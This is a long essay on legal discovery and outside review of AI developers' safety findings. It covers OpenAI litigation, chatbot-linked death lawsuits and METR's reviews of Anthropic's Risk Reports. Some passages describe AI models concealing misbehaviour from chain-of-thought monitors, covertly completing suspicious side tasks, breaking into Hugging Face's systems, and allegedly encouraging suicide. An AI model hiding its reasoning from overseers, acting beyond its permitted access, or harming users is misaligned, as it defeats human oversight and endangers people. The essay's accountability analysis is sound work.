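Workday kept its bias tests private, but OpenAI has had to give its opponents a great deal of material. Newspapers and authors accuse it of infringing their copyrights by training models on their work, and a federal court in New York is hearing their cases together. In March 2026 the parties told the court they had produced more than a million documents, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026).

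These lawsuits are about copying rather than safety, but the same federal discovery rules would apply if someone sued in federal court over a model that helped cause a disaster.

### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, which record what users typed and how the model answered. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court for a sample of 120 million. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) recounts that OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and that the plaintiffs accepted. In October OpenAI offered instead to search that sample for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the conversations that matched.

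Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and, on 7 November 2025, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs (Wang, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

OpenAI had argued that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' works were irrelevant. The judges disagreed because OpenAI's defence is that its training was fair use. Fair use permits some copying without permission, and one factor is whether the new use harms the market for the original. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that answers containing no copied text could still show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers and books.

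OpenAI also objected that the order would invade its users' privacy. Stein thought three safeguards addressed this concern: the sample was a tiny part of the logs, OpenAI would remove personal details, and a protective order governed how the plaintiffs could use the sample. OpenAI cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had given the company their words voluntarily. He also found no rule that a judge must choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

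In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. A plaintiff in an injury case could similarly ask for conversations from before a safeguard existed, to show what it would have prevented.

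Wang refused to make The New York Times produce about 80,000 entries from its employees' AI logs. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) notes that checking them for privileged material would have taken over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. OpenAI has to produce 108 million logs, even though there are far more of them, because they bear on a central question in the case, and it has software to remove the personal details.

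A plaintiff could probably obtain a safety finding more easily than these logs. A report on whether a model could help make a biological weapon, for example, is fairly short and usually contains no customer conversations, so the developer could not cite users' privacy as a reason to withhold it. The developer could still ask for a protective order to guard trade secrets or dangerous technical details.

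### The deleted books

The authors suing OpenAI also wanted to know what its lawyers had told it about two datasets it no longer used. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, an online collection. The company made the two datasets from these books, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. Class Plaintiffs' *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) stresses that, by OpenAI's own account, the company has never deleted any other training dataset.

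Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, describes how OpenAI's explanation for deleting the datasets changed. In March 2024 its outside lawyers wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". Ten months later one of its in-house lawyers testified that lawyers had taken part in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel stopped him from saying more. The company then withdrew its earlier letters, replaced them with versions that did not mention non-use, and claimed that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged.

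In October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages and emails about its training process, the deletion and its plans to acquire more books. She found that most of the messages she reviewed did not qualify as legal advice and so were not privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). Slack arguments among safety staff about whether a model is ready for release would probably not be privileged either.

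In November Wang ruled that OpenAI had also waived privilege over its exchanges with lawyers, partly because it had put its state of mind in issue. If a company tells a jury that it honestly believed its conduct was lawful, it must let the other side see its lawyers' advice, because they may have told it that its conduct was unlawful. OpenAI had not made that claim outright, but it had denied wilful copyright infringement, for which a court can award up to $150,000 per work. Wang treated the denial as a claim of good faith. Her ruling covered all of OpenAI's 2022 communications with in-house counsel about why it had deleted the data, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025).

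Stein told OpenAI at a hearing in January that its changes of position were "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But on 6 February he set Wang's order aside. He reasoned that a defendant who denies acting wilfully is only making the plaintiffs prove their case. Claiming good faith would mean offering evidence of its own beliefs, which OpenAI had promised not to do.

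OpenAI therefore kept its lawyers' advice private by giving up a possible defence. It can still dispute the facts, but it would risk its privilege if its employees told the jury they had believed their actions were lawful. Stein also agreed with Wang that the authors had not shown enough to invoke the crime-fraud exception. He noted that OpenAI had since recovered and handed over copies of the datasets, although the authors say the copies are incomplete.

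A developer facing a negligence claim would have an easier choice than OpenAI did. Negligence depends mainly on what a reasonable company would have done, so the developer can defend itself with evidence of what it tested and repaired, without mentioning its lawyers. It would put its legal privilege at risk if an executive testified that the company believed a release complied with an AI safety law. A company might be tempted to offer that testimony to avoid punitive damages.

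Stein's ruling also bears directly on outside review. Wang had held that OpenAI waived privilege by giving "non-use" as a reason for the deletion. Stein answered that this statement revealed no legal advice, and he quoted a 2025 appeals court decision that "the disclosure of non-privileged material never waives the attorney-client privilege". That principle is general, so it should also let a developer show a reviewer its engineers' test results and keep its lawyers' comments on them private, though this is an inference from a trial judge's ruling in a copyright case.

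### Deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Particle's *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* reports that the company cited more than 100 crisis prompts in his chats, accused him of misusing the product and invoked Section 230.

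Families who have the chat transcripts know what ChatGPT told their relatives, but they need OpenAI's internal records to show what the company knew about such conversations and what it could have done to prevent them. Most of their public statements about this are still allegations.

Tech Justice Law, a group that represents several families, says in a case over the death of a user named Amaurie that OpenAI rushed its GPT-4o model to market while "bypassing meaningful safety testing". Internal schedules and messages would be strong evidence of negligence if they showed that managers had cut tests short over staff objections. The same records would help OpenAI's defence if it did test the model properly.

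The families also allege that OpenAI could have built a safer product. California juries can find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and they may consider whether a safer design was feasible. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines say OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

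The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died after stopping her medication, make a similar argument from a public document. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice is weaker. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* quotes the family's claim that the defendants "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". OpenAI has not yet answered in court, but it told reporters that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

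The comparison with copyright is weaker evidence than the families suggest, because it is harder for a program to tell a dangerous question about medicine from a harmless one than to check an answer against a published text. OpenAI's own trials of a filter for self-harm or medical advice would be better evidence, if it ran any. They would help the families a great deal if the filter worked well but was never released to users, and would help OpenAI if the filter blocked thousands of people from useful information.

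These cases are at an early stage. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California's state courts (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The order paused the cases until a trial judge took over, but the parties still had to negotiate over any discovery already under way (Superior Court of California, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the trial judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

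Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. A state lawsuit blames ChatGPT for her death, and a federal lawsuit blames it for his. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead. OpenAI may therefore face demands for similar records in both courts at once.

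In an older case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, writes that Character.AI later settled the case. Because the settlement came before a trial, no jury weighed the company's internal records or decided whether the product was defective.

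OpenAI's defences could force it to hand over more records. Its fair-use defence made millions of unrelated conversations relevant in the copyright cases. In a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiff will probably ask what OpenAI's monitoring systems detected in the gunman's conversations and in similar ones. This prediction follows from the reasoning that Wang and Stein used about fair use.

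### Evidence from Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. He lost in 2026 because he had sued too late, but his case made many of the company's records public. techyes (2026), which reposted an article from The Verge, reported before the trial that the court had unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of the sworn pretrial testimony of Sam Altman and two former board members who played key roles in firing him in 2023.

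Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified about a document he had written at the request of the company's independent directors. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he did not send it to Altman because he feared that Altman "would just find a way to make [the directors' discussions] disappear". Sutskever had been careful about who received the document but still had to answer questions about it under oath, so a developer can't assume that a safety warning sent only to a few directors will stay with them.

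At the trial, former board member Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. This is one witness's account, and her ties to Musk may have influenced it, since she works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. It covers how OpenAI made a release decision, not what any test of ChatGPT found. In an injury case, though, similar testimony could help to show that the people responsible for oversight had no chance to object before a release.

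The copyright plaintiffs learned from Musk's case that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept a journal, and in March 2026 Wang ordered the company to give them portions of it. On 21 May she also ordered OpenAI to produce four deposition transcripts from Musk's case (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs' motion to get depositions*, 2026). The witnesses were Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and a person OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf.

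Wang said, as quoted by MLex (2026), that the testimony was relevant to OpenAI's commercial activities and that the plaintiffs could use it to challenge the same witnesses if they later contradicted it. OpenAI handed over the transcripts without the documents that lawyers had shown the witnesses. In June, Wang gave OpenAI until the next afternoon to produce the documents or pay $100 a day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits* (2026).

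A developer therefore cannot judge a document's legal risk only by the lawsuit it expects. Musk sued over OpenAI's corporate purpose, and newspapers are now using his evidence in a copyright claim. An injured person's lawyers could similarly obtain a safety finding that a developer handed over in a contract dispute. A protective order can slow this down, but the second court may still order the developer to produce its own copy.

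### What sharing a report adds

An unprivileged report is already discoverable, so giving it to a reviewer does not change that. But sharing the report creates other material and increases the number of people who hold it.

A plaintiff can subpoena the reviewer under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers people and organisations outside the lawsuit. The reviewer's copy of a report is useful to the plaintiff mainly if the developer has lost or deleted its own, or has produced an edited version. A developer that preserves its records properly has little reason to worry about such a subpoena.

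Correspondence between the developer and the reviewer is a more serious concern. They may argue over which tests to run, which results the reviewer can see and how strongly to word a conclusion. A review can therefore create evidence that would look terrible in court, such as an email asking the reviewer to soften a warning. The two could reduce the risk by agreeing in advance that the developer may correct factual errors and mark trade secrets for redaction but may not edit the reviewer's opinions. Their correspondence would still be discoverable, but most of it would be of little use to a plaintiff.

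The contract also affects how easily a plaintiff can get the reviewer's notes. Workday did not have to produce its customers' data because it had no legal right to demand that data from them. By the same logic, a developer whose contract entitles it to the reviewer's working papers could probably be made to hand them over. If the contract gives the developer no such right, the plaintiff would have to seek the papers from the reviewer.

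No subpoena to an AI evaluator such as METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research appears to have made the news. That is weak evidence that none exists, because parties often serve subpoenas without publicity. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI did subpoena several outside non-profit groups that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project. Those groups campaign on AI policy and had not reviewed models for OpenAI.

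State investigators have subpoenaed OpenAI. Florida prosecutors sought its policies and internal training materials on users' threats of harm (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Around the start of October 2026, California issued a broader subpoena covering cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

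After OpenAI published an edited account of the Hugging Face incident, Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company had "redacted many important details" and demanded documents and answers to 16 questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

If a plaintiff subpoenaed an evaluator, Rule 45 would offer some protection. The plaintiff must take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden, and a judge can narrow or cancel a subpoena that asks for trade secrets or confidential research. A judge can also excuse an expert whom neither side has hired from giving opinions based on a study that no party requested. This last protection fits an evaluator that tested a public model on its own initiative, but fits poorly if the developer being sued had asked for the review. Answering a subpoena can still be expensive for a small organisation, so an evaluator has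 good reason to ask for a contract term requiring the developer to cover its legal costs.

### The value of a review in court

A review also creates evidence that can help the developer. The table gives predictions for a negligence suit, based on general rules about notice and reasonable care. None is a court's holding about AI.

| Reviewer's opinion | What the developer does | Likely effect in court |
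|---|---|---|
| The safeguards work | Releases the model | Helps the developer, unless it hid important results from the reviewer |
| The safeguards fail | Repairs them and asks for another test | Shows that the developer knew of the danger, but also that it took care |
| The safeguards fail | Releases anyway and records a technical reason for disagreeing | Uncertain; the jury has to choose between experts |
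| The safeguards fail | Releases anyway without a reason | Strong evidence of notice, and possible support for punitive damages |
| None, because nobody outside has seen the results | Releases the model | The plaintiff relies on the developer's own results and may argue that a careful company would have sought a review |

Because of the rule against hearsay, the developer could normally offer a favourable report to show what it knew before the release, but not to prove that the model was safe. To prove safety, it would usually need the reviewer to testify, and the plaintiff could then cross-examine the reviewer about every test that went badly.

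Published findings can also help both sides. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* discusses a case over legal advice from ChatGPT, in which either side could use OpenAI's system card, its published report on a model's safety. Plaintiffs could use the card to show that OpenAI shapes its models' answers rather than neutrally hosting other people's words. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the card warned the public of the remaining risks. The article favours the plaintiffs' reading, but this is a commentator's prediction.

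An independent review has one clear advantage over a review by lawyers, because a developer can show the jury the outside evaluator's report and the repairs that followed while keeping its lawyers' advice private. If the developer uses a study directed by its lawyers to prove that it took care, it cannot keep that study privileged.

The benefits of review probably outweigh the added legal risk for a developer that intends to act on the findings. Some families of ChatGPT users are asking for a similar review. The parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who died by suicide in April 2026, want the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

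If a developer plans to release its model whatever the reviewer finds, however, a written warning would add to its liability without changing its decision, so its lawyers would have a sound reason to advise against asking for a review. The company has the most to gain from avoiding a review when the public most needs one, as with a hazard that costs too much to repair.

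## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

A developer can promise to accept outside review before it knows what the reviewer will find. Anthropic has partly done this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that includes rules on who may read the company's safety findings and what it may withhold. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, which safeguards it uses and how much risk it thinks remains. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, approve each report. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

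Anthropic's own experts write these reports to inform and explain decisions about its models, so privilege probably does not cover them. When Anthropic shares a report, it has more reason to worry about trade secrets, dangerous technical details and how a plaintiff might use the contents than about losing privilege.

### Who reads which version

| Reader | What Anthropic promises to share | What it may leave out |
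|---|---|---|
| The public | A redacted report | Anything covered by four listed grounds, or by others it does not list |
| Staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted report | Highly sensitive details |
| At least 200 employees | The full report | Nothing |
| The board and the Trust | The report and the staff's internal feedback on it | The policy lists no redactions |
| Outside reviewers | Every section, to at least one reviewer | Only what the law forbids Anthropic to share, or what it must withhold to keep a legal right |

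Anthropic's grounds for redacting the public version are legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Legal compliance includes complying with contracts with other companies. Intellectual property includes trade secrets and "other confidential business information", which need not meet the legal test for a trade secret.

Anthropic's list of four reasons for redaction doesn't include privilege or fear of lawsuits, but the company writes that its reasons are "not limited to" these. It could therefore comply with the policy and still remove a passage because a plaintiff might use it. Since July, however, the policy has required Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version. The company also aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many will be very general.

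### When Anthropic must get a review

Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly helped double the rate of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

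An outside review is required only if both conditions hold. Anthropic could redact most of its findings on biological weapons without needing a review, as long as none of its models had reached the threshold for automating research. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached that threshold.

The Trust can close this gap. Anthropic (2026) explains that version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can use these powers well because it sees both the report and the staff's criticisms of it. Whether the company's legal privilege covers trustees is unsettled, but that matters little here. A greater weakness is that the review may be private, so the public might never learn what the reviewer concluded.

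Reviewers need experience testing models for dangerous capabilities, and they must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company also says it should not pick teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with AI developers. It sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

### What a reviewer's copy may omit

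Under section 3.6.2 of the policy, Anthropic may redact reviewers' copies of its risk reports only to comply with legal prohibitions or "to maintain our legal rights". For example, the company might remove information if sharing it would endanger its legal right to treat it as confidential (footnote 12). Anthropic calls this "an uncommon situation" and adds that it would not redact something merely because it was sensitive or might leak.

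The example fits attorney-client privilege best. Suppose a Risk Report quoted a lawyer's advice that releasing a model might break an AI safety statute. Showing that passage to an outside reviewer would probably waive the privilege, so Anthropic would have a sound reason to remove it, and the reviewer would still have the test results.

Anthropic would probably need the exception for trade secrets only if a reviewer refused to sign a confidentiality agreement or insisted on a right to publish whatever it learned.

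The exception does not seem to cover a company's fear that a finding will become evidence, because sharing an unprivileged report gives up no legal right to withhold it in court. This is an inference from the wording, and a lawyer could argue for a broader reading, since "legal rights" is wider than the example in the footnote.

Anthropic decides when the exception applies, and its duty to disclose redactions covers only the public version. The public would learn that something was missing from a reviewer's copy only if the reviewer mentioned it. The policy allows reviewers to do that and to publish anything else they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information.

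### The 2025 pilot

The evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety findings three times. The first review covered a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described the exercise as a trial of a possible accountability process.

Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the redacted version, and asked it to judge the redactions by four criteria:

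- **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

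The same four criteria now appear in Anthropic's policy. The last, which concerns whether a redaction is material to a disagreement, is narrow. A reviewer may agree with a conclusion because of evidence that the public cannot see. Redacting that evidence is then not material to any disagreement, but readers still cannot check the conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found Anthropic's redactions small, properly marked and reasonable. Anthropic had removed details of how it filtered data, trained its models and changed them between generations, which could plausibly have helped its competitors. Some of the missing text supported METR's view that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR told readers that this text mattered to its assessment and recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final public version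 mentioned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power but did not include the estimate.

The most useful result of the pilot came from a questionnaire in which METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Some were about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers read this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training rewards or penalises what the model writes there, the model may learn to keep its misbehaviour out of the text.

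Anthropic first replied that its training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem. Anthropic had been wrong about its own training and learned this because METR asked. It had not redacted the mistake or withheld it as privileged.

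### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR published a review of each version that month (METR, 2026). By then the model had been on sale for weeks, so the review could not influence its release. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks of use.

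Anthropic had made five redactions, labelling four as intellectual-property protection and one as public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) broadly accepts these labels but corrects two. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR thought the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security.

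METR judged that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. Overall, the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions, so readers of the public version were not missing much in this case.

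Anthropic's answers in private correspondence made more difference. METR asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic trains its models by rewarding success on simulated tasks, and one of METR's concerns was that the report contained too little information on whether these tasks taught the model to seek power. METR classed this as a significant issue, then reduced it to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks. Some doubt remained because the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, though Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

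Private information could also make METR more worried. One test measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The disclosure made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

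METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included these private answers in the report. Its judgement on redactions therefore covered five passages that Anthropic had written and then removed, but not information that Anthropic had never included. A developer could avoid redactions by leaving out everything sensitive from the start. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by asking reviewers whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks.

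### Anthropic's control over publication

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read each review before publication. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. It told readers about the rewording and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the information left out.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the Opus 4.6 review. A veto could have been more harmful than a redaction, because readers would not have seen any of METR's criticism. METR had some protection because Anthropic allowed it to say publicly that it was doing a review, so people would have noticed if none had followed. METR wrote that it hoped to remove the veto from future agreements.

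A general veto would be hard to reconcile with version 3.4 of the policy, which lets reviewers publish anything that is not confidential. Trade secrecy does not justify a veto either, because a company can protect its secrets by removing particular sentences. It would need to stop the whole review only if it wanted to protect its reputation.

### An error in a staff survey

METR's third review covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

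Five of the 16 people at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a significant problem with the report, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises other objections to the survey, based partly on survey questions that Anthropic had not published. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw no chance. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level,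 which might have encouraged reassuring answers.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR based its conclusion on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there was no credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. It prepared a second version of the review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey.

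Anthropic could have vetoed this review too but did not, which is some evidence that the company will tolerate criticism. However, METR had accepted Anthropic's main conclusion, and nobody has yet seen how the company would respond to a reviewer who decided that a model was too dangerous to release.

The error about the survey also shows why access to underlying records matters more than access to redacted text. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in this section, and the false statement was public. METR found the error because it could ask what the statement was based on. The February report did contain redactions elsewhere, and its table of contents lists an appendix whose title and text Anthropic removed.

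### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering information up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had used these platforms, mostly contractors vetted by outside vendors. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

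A cautious litigation lawyer might have advised against disclosing this. If someone had used those platforms to prepare an attack, victims could have quoted Anthropic's admission that many vendors could not screen out even unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic published it anyway, so fear of lawsuits does not always keep a damaging finding secret. But the legal risk was probably modest, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

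Anthropic redacted one incident in full. It had given a Claude model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and instructed it to look for anything that the draft report misrepresented, omitted or redacted too heavily. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published the results. They included the criticisms that the redacted incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and that the company could have described it more abstractly. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

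An AI model can search far more of a company's records in 24 minutes than METR's staff could in a month, without any secrets leaving the company. But the company trained the model, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish its comments. Outsiders cannot check the complaint about the incident or Anthropic's reasons for redacting the incident.

This looks like a good case for the Trust to use its new power to request an outside review. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one and argues that it should at least do so next time. Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, which suggests that no model had reached the policy's threshold. Without a request from the Trust, Anthropic therefore apparently had no duty to get a review. A Risk Report can thus omit a whole incident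 without anyone outside the company having to read the report.

### How a reviewer can check private claims

Because METR relied on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire during the 2025 pilot, it tried several ways to test them. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that staff who knew of errors could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately.

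The interviews could have exposed a false statement while revealing little new to METR, which had already received Anthropic's answers in confidence. But METR managed to interview only one employee before it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but one account is weak evidence about a long list of claims. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

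Anthropic's rule that at least 200 employees must see the full report works in a similar way. If the public version misleads readers, many people inside will know, and the policy lets them report a possible violation anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These measures give an outside reviewer some reassurance, though employees who own shares in Anthropic have a reason to stay quiet.

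Technology can reduce how much each side has to reveal. In principle, a developer and a reviewer could run a test inside a sealed computing environment that releases only the score. The reviewer would not get access to the model itself, and the test questions would stay hidden from the developer, who therefore could not train the model to pass them. Similarly, a program could read the developer's training records and report only how much the computing power used had changed between two models.

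Such a system would protect trade secrets better than a promise of confidentiality, because the reviewer would have no secrets to leak. But it can only answer questions somebody thinks to ask, using records the developer has supplied. It would not have shown METR that a survey response was missing unless METR had already suspected the total was wrong. It also cannot replace experts arguing about what a result means, which is how METR settled many of its objections.

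### What METR's experience proves

Anthropic gave METR information about its training methods that competitors would value, and METR used it to write public criticism without revealing the details. This is good evidence that a developer can share trade secrets with an outside reviewer in practice, although no court has ruled on these disclosures.

The reviews are less informative about privilege. METR does not mention receiving any legal advice, and its four criteria and lists of issues concern technical evidence. It found mistakes in Anthropic's account of its training and its survey without needing the views of the company's lawyers. A developer that withholds test results because some related documents are privileged would have to explain why METR could do useful work without such documents.

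Publishing outside reviews still carries legal risk. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. If Anthropic ignored this advice and an unmonitored model then caused harm, a plaintiff could quote the recommendation in court. Lawyers who handle data breaches keep recommendations out of writing for this reason, but Anthropic let METR publish this one.

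Anthropic helped design METR's process for reviewing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that also included Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information from any of the four had been important to its conclusions.

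This makes it harder for a developer to argue that sharing safety findings in confidence is commercially impossible. But all four companies volunteered, and companies are more likely to volunteer when they expect tolerable conclusions from a reviewer. A developer with worse findings could decline to take part. Anthropic could also change its policy with its board's approval after consulting the Trust.

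## Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic by law firms and evaluators

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports started from documents the company had already written. After an incident, someone has to gather the evidence first, and the company usually decides whether that is a law firm, an outside evaluator or its own staff. Its choice affects how much the public finds out.

### WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's removal

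OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and four days later the company decided to take him back. The journalist Ronan Farrow, who spent 18 months reporting on Altman, says in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the directors who fired Altman demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving the board. On 8 December a special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Farrow says Altman had helped install the two directors who oversaw the investigation.

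WilmerHale reviewed how OpenAI was run and did not assess any model. The review is relevant here because lawyers collected the evidence and reported to the client that had hired them.

OpenAI announced the result in March 2024. WilmerHale had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. The summary of its findings is six paragraphs long. The firm found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

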